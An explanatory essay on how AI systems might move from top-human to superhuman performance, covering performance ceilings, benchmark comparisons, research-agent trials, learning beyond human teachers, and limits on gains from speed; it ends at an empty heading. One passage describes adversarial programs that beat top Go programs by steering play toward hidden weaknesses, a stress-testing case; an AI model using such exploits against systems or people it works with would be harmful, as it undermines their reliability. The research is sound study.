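# From top-human to superhuman AI: what speed, scale and further training can add, and where human performance may already be near the limit

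## What is claimed, what is denied, and how "superhuman" is measured

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than the best human, under stated limits of time, cost and tools. Computers reached that point in chess around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and later programs reached it in Go and shogi. For most other work, it is unclear what will happen after a system matches the best people. Some researchers expect it to surpass them soon afterward, because software that matches an expert will also run faster than the expert, exist in many copies and keep improving with training. Others think that in some fields the best people already do about as well as possible, because luck and missing information decide the rest. Both could be right about different tasks, and much of the disagreement is over which tasks fit which view.

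### How developers train a language model

Language models are the systems most in dispute, and their training has two main stages. Developers first train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that did come next, and repeats this over an enormous amount of human writing. The result, called a base model, scores well by predicting human writing as it is, including its errors. If a passage opens like a weak student's essay, the best prediction is that it will continue like one.

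Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the actions behind the well-rewarded attempts more likely. The rewards can come from people, from a second model trained to predict people's scores, or from a verifier, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests. A verifier rewards a correct answer that no person would have found as much as a familiar one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company's flagship model went through both stages, along with work on making it do what people intend.

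### The two arguments, step by step

People who expect AI to pass the best humans soon after matching them rely on roughly these steps:

1. Developers can train each part of a system until it does its own task about as well as the best human experts. (Such a part is a top-human component.)
2. Once trained, the parts run faster than people, and their owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows.
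3. Further training, against opponents or against checked results, can push the parts past the people whose work they learned from.
4. A system made of such parts therefore outperforms any human at the whole job.

Writers emphasize different routes from human-level to superhuman AI. Deni Ellis Béchard, in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, imagines human-level judgment combined with vast knowledge, working memory and speed. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that an AI could learn human patterns of reasoning and then apply them faster and with fewer errors. An informal note, *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance*, emphasizes training instead, claiming that a near-human model plus some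 measure of what "better" looks like is enough for rapid progress past people.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases the company's safety plans on the assumption that there is "no human ceiling", and gives three reasons. AI already beats everyone at several well-defined tasks, including chess, Go and predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. Systems are becoming more general, so the list should grow. The company also looked for principled arguments that progress would stop at human parity and found none.

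The objection runs as follows:

1. Every task has a ceiling, the best performance any system could reach with the information available.
2. In some important tasks the ceiling lies just above the best humans, and what remains is irreducible uncertainty, which no forecaster could remove.
3. Speed, copies and training can bring a system closer to the ceiling but cannot raise it.
4. In those tasks, a system that starts at top-human level has little left to gain.

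Suppose, for example, that a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time and people bet on each toss. The best policy is to call heads every time, which is right 60% of the time. Someone who calls heads at random on 60% of tosses, and tails on the others, is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The human range, which is the span from an ordinary competent person to the best one, therefore runs from 52% to 60%. The headroom, which is the distance from the best human to the ceiling, is zero. A machine that makes a million calls a second will also score 60%, and so will a thousand machines that vote. Only new information would help, such as a camera that tracks the spin, and it would do so by raising the ceiling.

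The coin example also shows that the range of human performance is no guide to how much room remains above the best person. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* judges that range to be large, relative to the space below it, on tasks people care about. That is only a reason to think skill matters in those tasks.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that real-world forecasting has a ceiling too, because errors accumulate as a forecast reaches further ahead and the computation needed for exact simulation grows exponentially. Past some horizon, he writes, "further computational power doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates" (quoted in Sotala 2016, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*). Sotala accepts that such limits exist but replies that this doesn't mean humans are anywhere near them. His example is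 weather forecasting, which was mostly guesswork until modern meteorological theory made it a field where expertise improves predictions. A forecaster before then could easily have mistaken a lack of knowledge for a limit on what can be predicted.

Google DeepMind's fruitless search is therefore compatible with Lawrence's argument. Lawrence explains why a ceiling should exist, but not why it should be at the level of the best humans. Researchers have to find out empirically where it is for each task. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that AI has little room to outperform humans in long-range planning, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued the same for forecasting and persuasion. In chess, there was clearly a lot of room above the best humans.

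### Which kind of superintelligence would follow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that a quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, just as people can do work that other animals cannot.

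Running a top-human system faster produces a speed superintelligence almost by definition. Copying it produces a collective superintelligence only if the job divides into pieces that workers can do in parallel and the workers can easily share results. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one.

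Quality is the harder case. Speed and numbers may improve some answers, because a fast expert can use the time saved to think for longer and a group can combine different kinds of knowledge. Bostrom also held that each form of superintelligence could eventually be used to produce the others. But on a fixed task, a system can only surpass the best human answers if they leave room for improvement, however it produces its own. The ceiling objection therefore applies to gains in quality, not to gains in speed or cost. A forecaster no more accurate than the best person, but able to answer a thousand questions in a minute, would still be very valuable, and many people would call it superhuman.

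### Better than whom, and under what conditions

Chess allows an unusually clean comparison because players have Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. If d is player A's rating minus player B's, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 points about 0.76, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares the strongest chess program of 2024, rated 3643, with the highest-rated human ever, Magnus Carlsen, who reached 2882 in 2014. The gap of 761 points gives the program an expected score of 0.988. This figure is rough because programs and people are rated on separate lists, but nobody doubts that the program is stronger.

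Elo measures relative strength, so it cannot show how far either player is from perfect play. Rating gaps also shrink when luck decides more games. If dice mattered so much that a perfect player beat the best human in only 55% of games, the perfect player would lead by about 35 points.

Outside games, writers disagree about whom a superhuman AI must outperform. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin, Lerchner and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard, requiring superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also compares AI with teams of experts, and gives both sides the same tasks, infrastructure and price caps. For each family of tasks, it divides the AI's average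 lead by the standard error of that lead and counts the family as a win if the result reaches a threshold such as 2.

That rule can show that a lead is real without showing that it is large. With enough tasks, the standard error shrinks until a lead of half a percentage point passes. Where there is little room to improve on human performance, a system could be superhuman by this test but hardly more useful than a good expert.

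*Pathways to AGI* (2026) concludes that human-level intelligence is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold", and a 2025 mathematics competition supports this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, wanted a human baseline for FrontierMath, its benchmark of 300 hard problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the competition, in which about forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts met at MIT in eight teams of four or five. They had 4.5 hours for 23 problems, with internet access but no generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading model on the benchmark, attempted the same problems.

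| Comparison | Humans | o4-mini | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 22% | AI, by less than one problem |
| Top of the teams' usual range | 26% | 22% | Humans, by one problem |
| Problems that at least one team solved | 35% | 22% | Humans |
| Average team, reweighted to the full benchmark's mix of difficulty | about 30% | about 37% | AI |
| At least one team, reweighted in the same way | 52% | about 37% | Humans |

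Every row has a flaw. Crediting humans with any problem that at least one team solved gives them eight attempts against the model's one. Averaging the teams penalises them for gaps in expertise, since no team had a specialist in all four advanced fields. The reweighting is shaky, as Epoch AI concedes, because it implies a score of 37% for o4-mini on the full benchmark, where the model scored 19%. The time spent also differed. The model took 5 to 20 minutes a problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, and Epoch AI suspected that people would have gained a lot from a longer contest.

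The scores are out of date. OpenAI now reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark's hardest tier, and at that level the choice of row matters much less.

Tools can change a score as much as a change of opponent can. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls. Either score can be defended, the lower because its setup treats every company's model alike, and the higher because the adapter removes a handicap that no human player has, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago.

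A system can also perform well on average but badly in the worst case, most visibly in Go. Researchers trained adversarial programs that beat the top Go programs by finding hidden weaknesses, even though the researchers themselves can beat these adversaries fairly easily. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team now uses the term "typically superhuman". A good average may be enough for a task with no opponent, but a 95% win rate gives little assurance against an opponent who can steer play towards a weakness.

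Some tests cannot register a superhuman result. Cunningham (2023) observed in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that many benchmarks treat human labels as the truth, so a model loses marks when it is right and the labellers were wrong.

### Strong parts and a weak one

The case for rapid progress past humans starts from a system whose parts are all at top-human level. Today's systems are uneven, and can be excellent at most of a job but poor at one piece of it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an AI agent, which is a language model in a scaffold that supplies tools, steps and helper copies of the model. One question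 concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data reaching a model for tables has drifted from what the model expects.

The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, credits for running experiments, and access to the open web. The original papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

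The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to patch a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the team's eleven collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve.

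The research itself failed. The reviewers gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic data, dropped the ambitious ones within hours and wrote up negative results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A helper copy assigned to review drafts never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

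The unspent budget matters for the claims about speed and copies because these agents were already fast and had money left over, but lacked the judgement to use it. When a job succeeds only if every part succeeds, its chance of success is no higher than that of its weakest part, however good the others are. A hundred copies of the agent would write a hundred papers, which is useful only if something can pick out a good one. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. They cannot tell whether their reviewer was reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

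The sample is small, at two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the questions in their own way. The team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, discloses that some of its core members have publicly said runaway self-improvement is unlikely to be imminent. But the agents' papers exceeded the conference's page limit and failed their own reviewer's standard, so the verdict is hard to attribute to bias.

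A flawed scaffold doesn't convincingly explain the failures either, because most of them recurred when the team reran the question about tabular data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent did find a real dataset, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days and again made no novel contribution. The team could not test Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, on equal terms because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research, and GPT-6 Astra came out only after the study. The scores may therefore already understate what the best systems can do, and a rerun with newer models would be needed to show whether their judgement now matches their engineering.

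## How a model trained on human work can do better than the humans

A base model is trained to predict what people wrote, so it seems that it could at best write as well as they do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *Transcendence*. Suppose several teachers answer the same questions, and a model trains on all their answers mixed together. With unlimited data, the model that predicts best is the one whose probabilities match the mixture. If three teachers are right 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, a model that samples from those probabilities is right 50% of the time. Such a model can't beat its best teacher, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

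The proof assumes that the model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, that every teacher is equally likely to answer any given question, and that the test contains only questions of a kind the teachers have answered. Real models can break all three assumptions. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model that does so can average out its teachers' errors, draw on the right specialist, or combine knowledge that no single teacher had in full.

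### Averaging out errors

Suppose a chess position has one right move, and the human players a model learns from choose it 40% of the time and each of six wrong moves 10% of the time. A model that samples from these probabilities will also be right 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most likely move will always be right in this position. Picking the most likely move is in effect taking a vote among the players. Most of the votes are for wrong moves, but the right move still wins because those votes are split six ways.

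Suppose instead that the teachers share a misconception. They still play the right move 40% of the time, but they all play the same wrong move the other 60%, so a model that always picks the most likely move is always wrong.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely answer. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 puts almost all the probability on the most likely answer.

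| Temperature | Right moves when errors are scattered | Right moves when teachers share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The teachers are equally accurate in both columns. The result depends on whether the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, which is likely when people make mistakes independently. More data of the same kind won't remove a shared misconception, and neither will polling many copies of the model, since they all learned it.

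The gain can be very large when a model learns from enough independent experts. Abreu and colleagues took a large collection of real-world facts and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that the model couldn't rely on anything it had read before. They then simulated experts who believed some of the facts and were wrong about others. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model that learned from their writing and always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time.

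Zhang and colleagues tested the idea using a dataset of about a billion human chess games from Lichess, an online chess server. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, each on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained only the written moves and the result of each game, not the board or the rules. Each model then played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

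The researchers tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. Only at low temperatures did a model play better than everyone in its training data. At 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though the 1000 model was nearer 1450. Under the Elo formula, a lead of 450 points gives an expected score of about 0.93 against the strongest player the model had learned from. (The ratings were Glicko-2, a close relative of Elo, so the figure is approximate.)

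Most of this gain came from a few positions. For the 1000 model, playing at the lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they blunder at a key moment. Different players blunder in different ways, so a vote removes many blunders.

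The model trained on games capped at 1500 did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those players' moves were too similar. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but more than random mistakes separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. They measured how evenly players spread their choices over the legal moves, and found less variety in the games capped at 1500 than in those with lower caps. This supports their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the measure covers only positions that came up more than a hundred times, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

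This failure is more relevant than the two successes to a system that starts at top-human level. The best humans presumably make fewer careless errors, so a vote among them would remove fewer, and they may share the mistakes they still make. The experiment doesn't show how much a vote among grandmasters would add, because all the players were amateurs. Zhang and colleagues warn that averaging out errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that human experts can't.

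### Picking the right specialist

People who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so voting among them can fail badly. A model can still do well if most of what it reads about a subject comes from people who know it. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an exam that is half law and half cryptography, each scores 60%. If 80% of the text on each field comes from its specialist, a model that only samples from what it has read scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. If each person writes half the text on each field, the model scores 60%, the same as they do. If 80% of the text on each field comes from the non-specialist, the model scores 42%, worse than either of them.

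Abreu and colleagues state the condition for two teachers, a and b. A model that samples can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is how well a teacher does on a question, g is the probability that the text on that question came from that teacher, and E is the average over the test questions. In words, the teacher who knows more about a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it. The simulated experts bear this out. Even when each knew only 1% of the facts, the model became almost perfect with enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew. Its accuracy fell as the researchers made the experts write more about everything else.

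Human writing often meets the condition, but not always. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* points out that the people who write most about astrology are astrologers. When asked in 2023 for the characteristics of Virgos, GPT-4 listed them as if they were facts. Conspiracy theories and partisan politics may have the same problem, since the people who write most about them can be the least accurate.

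Selection gives a model breadth that no person has. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is equally knowledgeable about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. But on a purely legal question, selecting the right specialist only lets the model match that lawyer.

### Combining what no one person knew

Suppose an apple, a loaf and a cheese cost $10 together. Anna knows this total and that the loaf costs $3. Ben knows the total and that the cheese costs $2. Neither can work out the price of the apple, but a model that has read both of their notes can work out that it is $5. This is a simplified version of a derivation in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. The essay's possible real-world example is translation between two languages when no living person speaks both, though in 2023 its author, Tom Cunningham, knew of no explicit confirmation that a model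 could do this.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that take two steps. For example, one expert might know which company a person works for and another might know where that company is based, but neither knows where the person's employer is based. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on single facts from every expert, along with 80,000 two-step facts that at least one expert knew. They then tested it on two-step questions that no expert could have answered. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. It recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so its difficulty was in combining them.

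When the model could write out the intermediate step before answering, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues observe that writing out the step turns the problem back into picking the right specialist, because for each step there is an expert who knows the answer. Current models write out long chains of reasoning, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to how they perform.

This route works only if the teachers' knowledge fits into a common structure, as "works for" and "is based in" do here. The training data must also contain enough examples of joined facts that a general rule for joining them is simpler than memorizing every answer. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, but real experts can supply only so many. Rephrasing the single facts in varied ways raised the score slightly, from 34% to 37%.

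How far past people each route can go depends on the standard. Cunningham distinguishes four, which require a model's error to be no greater than:

- the error of a typical person;
- the error of everyone's answers averaged together;
- the error of the single best person;
- the error of whoever did best on each separate question.

Averaging and selection can meet the first three. Doing better than a tie on the last takes something else, such as combining knowledge. Cunningham adds that a model might be better than people at guessing which patterns to expect in data, or might use knowledge that people have but can't put into words. For example, many people can tell a good summary from a bad one without being able to write the good one. A model that has learned to predict their judgments can be used to search for a summary they would rate highly. In one experiment he cites, people preferred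 summaries produced this way to human-written ones 70% of the time, but he cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters rewarded.

None of this covers what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, which their framework leaves out.

### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Text records what its writers observed or looked up as well as what they could do, and predicting those observations and facts may take more ability than writing them down did. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list could pick 101 and 103 and multiply them to get 10,403. A model reading from left to right gets 10,403 first and must factor it to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage this for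 large primes, but he argues that predicting a text can require more ability than its author had.

Less contrived cases are common. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment showed, so predicting it well requires knowing how the experiment would turn out. A news story may report an event that nobody foresaw. To predict which mistake a particular person will make, a model may need to understand the task better than that person does. In each case, a model scores better if it improves beyond human ability, so training continues to favor improvement past the human level.

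The If Anyone Builds It website applies the argument to science. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent the late 1500s recording the positions of the planets but never found the laws of their motion. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's data to show that the planets move in ellipses. A model training on texts written up to 1601, including Brahe's journal, would have to predict each entry. It would score better if it predicted the position of Mars more accurately, including when Mars would seem to turn back. Training would therefore strengthen whatever in the model captured how planets move, even though Brahe didn't know how they do.

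Such knowledge could be easy to miss. Cunningham suggests that a model of this kind might answer "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" with the best human theory of the time, because a person would answer that way. If the prompt were instead the start of an observation record, such as "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the model might continue with its own, more accurate prediction. The example was hypothetical, and he had no clear case of a language model beating people in this way.

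Yudkowsky's essay claimed that predicting text is a harder task than being a human, which is more than this argument needs. One commenter replied that the comparison makes little sense, because human brains also predict their sensory input, and that task has no natural upper limit either. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel between brains and language models. In the discussion, Yudkowsky said he had meant only to rebut the idea that training on human text can't produce abilities beyond those of the humans who wrote it, and that narrower claim holds up.

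However, only experiments can settle how much a real model learns from prediction. Another commenter objected that we can infer little from what perfect prediction requires about how close a real network, with limited size and data, will get to it. A further objection, which a commenter attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that a model predicts well only when the preceding text is human, and that when it writes at length, it builds on its own mistakes. For example, if it wrongly reports in a chess commentary that a queen has been captured, the rest of the commentary will build on that error.

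### What models learned from orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment close to the Brahe example. They simulated planets in ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² > 0.9999), even for solar systems that weren't in its training data.

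The researchers then checked whether the model had found Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its sun is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A model that relied on this law should need only a few examples to start predicting forces correctly. The researchers supplied some true forces, trained the model further on them and asked it for the rest. Its answers were poor. They next used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and applied it to the model's predictions for five separate samples of solar systems. It found five different laws, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When a comparison program worked from the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

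The researchers had given the model two true forces from every solar system in this test, so within each system it only had to work out the effect of distance. This made the test fairer, because a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit and the model had little chance to learn it. The researchers also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the resulting law was still wrong.

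The model could predict orbits without Newton's laws because orbits are regular curves, and continuing a curve doesn't require knowing what causes it. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Their models' top choice of next move was legal more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board on which the same moves were legal. The original training had rewarded only predicting moves, and the model kept about as much information about the board as that required.

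These results support one part of the Brahe argument and count against another. The orbit model surely predicts planets better than Brahe could, although it learned from millions of clean simulations rather than one astronomer's notebook. But it didn't gain an understanding it could apply to new problems, which AI would need to discover new science. The If Anyone Builds It website cites studies like these when it concedes that modern language models are "not quite there yet", but maintains that nothing rules out such understanding in principle.

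Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the test to three general-purpose 2025 language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given a planet's full orbit, with the force filled in at 10 of 450 points, and had to predict the other values without being told they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models' training data certainly covered Newton's law, so they had failed to recognize where it applied. The test used only five solar systems and older models, so it is weak evidence about current AI.

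In a February 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue that the problem was the experiment's setup, not prediction as such. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that symbol 3,000 lies next to symbol 3,001. Training only partly made up for this, and inside the model a circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points. Because the model couldn't measure distances accurately, it was unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

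Liu and colleagues therefore supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the model would learn to cope with its own inaccuracies. The new model learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. To get from Kepler to Newton, they limited how far back it could look. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's position r approximately follows

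r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Someone who can calculate a needs only the last two positions, whereas fitting an ellipse is easier with a long stretch of the orbit. With a long history available, the model fitted ellipses. With a short one, it developed an internal representation of the gravitational force.

So a network trained to predict positions can learn something like Newton's law, but the task was made easier for this one. The people who chose the short history already knew that Newton's law needs no more than that. Their simplified data also gave the sun the same pull in every solar system, so the model didn't have to discover the role of mass. Researchers looking for an unknown law wouldn't know which restriction to impose. They could try several and keep the model that does best on new problems, but only if they could check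 the answers.

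## What running faster adds

A model that never becomes more skilled than its teachers could still work faster than they do. Its owner could use the speed to get the same work sooner, get more work in the same time, or let the model think for longer before a deadline. Only the longer thinking can improve a single answer, up to the point where more thought stops helping.

A lawyer might have one eight-hour day to check a contract. An equally good AI system that works 50 times faster could give the same opinion in about ten minutes, or check 50 contracts in the day. It could also put 50 days' worth of thought into the one contract, and might then find a clause the lawyer missed. But the extra time would add nothing if the lawyer had already found everything worth finding.

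Where more thinking time helps, each addition usually helps less than the one before. Suppose each doubling of thinking time adds 50 points to a chess player's Elo rating. Running 50 times faster provides 5.6 doublings, or about 280 points, which gives an expected score of 0.83 against an equally skilled player with the normal time. Gaining another 280 points would require running 2,500 times faster than normal. The system also has to use the extra time well, and the research agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues failed to do so.

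### How much faster AI works

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that AI could become much faster than people even if it never becomes much more intelligent. Electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons, and no law of nature limits thought to human speed.

Comparing a chip's clock speed with the firing rate of synapses is a misleading way to estimate how much faster AI thinks than the brain. The clock in a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, at least ten million times as often as a synapse, which typically fires between 1 and 100 times a second. However, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains that the chip completes no useful computation in one tick. On Nvidia's A100 chip, even an access to the L1 cache, a nearby memory, takes about 30 ticks, and a language model needs an enormous number of such operations to produce one word.

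Comparing output is more informative. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The following estimate uses round numbers for illustration:

1. A model that generates 100 tokens a second, at three-quarters of a word each, writes 4,500 words a minute. That is about 110 times as fast as a person who types 40 words a minute, and about 19 times as fast as a person reads at 240.
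2. If the model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, its lead over the typist falls from about 110 to about 10.
3. The model can work all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40. This multiplies its lead by 4.2, to about 43.

Each step of the estimate could be off by a large factor. Thinking limits most writers more than typing speed does, so they may finish only a few hundred words in a day. The estimate also ignores the time the model spends redoing work after mistakes and waiting for other software to run.

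A large programming job in 2026 gives some idea of how much these omissions matter. Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, and Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. By that estimate, Claude was about 33 times as fast. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so both the result and the human baseline come from an employee of the company that makes Claude.

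The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude at once, in four groups of 16. They translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, and each change went through two reviews designed to find fault with it. Each copy therefore averaged about three lines a minute. If a line of code is about ten tokens, each copy produced half a token of finished code a second, 200 times slower than the generation speed assumed above. Reading the old code, reasoning about it and reviewing the new code presumably account for most of the difference.

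It isn't even clear that a single copy worked faster than an engineer. Working around the clock provides 4.2 times as many hours, and 64 copies are 16 times as many workers as a team of four. Together, those two factors would make the job 67 times faster, twice the speed-up that Sumner estimated. (The copies may not all have been busy for the full 11 days, so this doesn't show that each was slower than a person.)

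### Amdahl's law

Even a very fast worker has to wait for whatever it can't speed up. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole job. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a fraction p of that time goes on work that can run s times faster. That work now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The job as a whole therefore speeds up by a factor of

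S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a 100-day project consists of 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for results. At 50 times normal speed, the thinking takes 1.6 days but the waiting still takes 20, so the project takes 21.6 days and finishes only 4.6 times faster. If thinking made up 95 of the 100 days, the project would finish 14.5 times faster.

| Share of the job that is thinking | 10 times faster thinking | 50 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited speed |
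|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 91.0 | 100 |

Once thinking is fast, speeding it up further saves little time unless the waiting also gets shorter. In a 100-day project that is 80% thinking and 20% waiting, going from 50 to 1,000 times normal thinking speed saves only about a day and a half.

The Bun project shows the same effect. Drafting took about two of the 11 days, so even instant drafting would have left about nine. Sumner had told the copies of Claude not to run slow commands, including Rust's build tool, while drafting. This avoided delays, but the finished draft didn't compile, and Claude needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 errors. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that he spent most of the 11 days watching the work, reading outputs by hand and changing Claude's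 instructions when something went wrong. The job was also unusually well suited to a fast worker, because the old program showed what the new one should do and an existing test suite with a million checks could be used to verify that it did.

Amdahl's law limits how soon a worker can finish one project, but not necessarily how many projects it can finish over time. In the 100-day example, the fast system is busy for only 1.6 of the 21.6 days and could work on a dozen other projects while it waits. If the wait is for plants to grow, they can all grow at once, and total output could rise almost 50-fold. If every project needs the same reviewer or machine, starting more projects only lengthens the queue.

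### Which parts stay slow

Some waiting is part of the task. A trial that measures survival five years after treatment takes five years, however fast the analysis is. Other delays come from people, such as a customer who has to try a product before commenting on it or a regulator who has to approve it.

AI research seems better placed, since it happens mostly on computers, but the computers themselves can slow it down. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI systems did all AI research while the supply of hardware stayed fixed. They identify two major obstacles to very rapid progress. Limited computing power restricts how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months.

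They expect both obstacles to slow progress but not necessarily to stop it from accelerating, because better algorithms can reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need. For example, OpenAI found that between 2012 and 2017, the computing power needed to run leading image-recognition algorithms at the same level of performance fell by a factor of 18. If the computing power needed for training fell as much, an 18-week training run would take one week on the same hardware. So the slow part of AI research can get shorter, unlike the five years in the medical trial. But that improvement took human researchers five years, and developers often use such savings to train larger models instead of finishing sooner.

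### Did AI 2027 ignore the bottlenecks?

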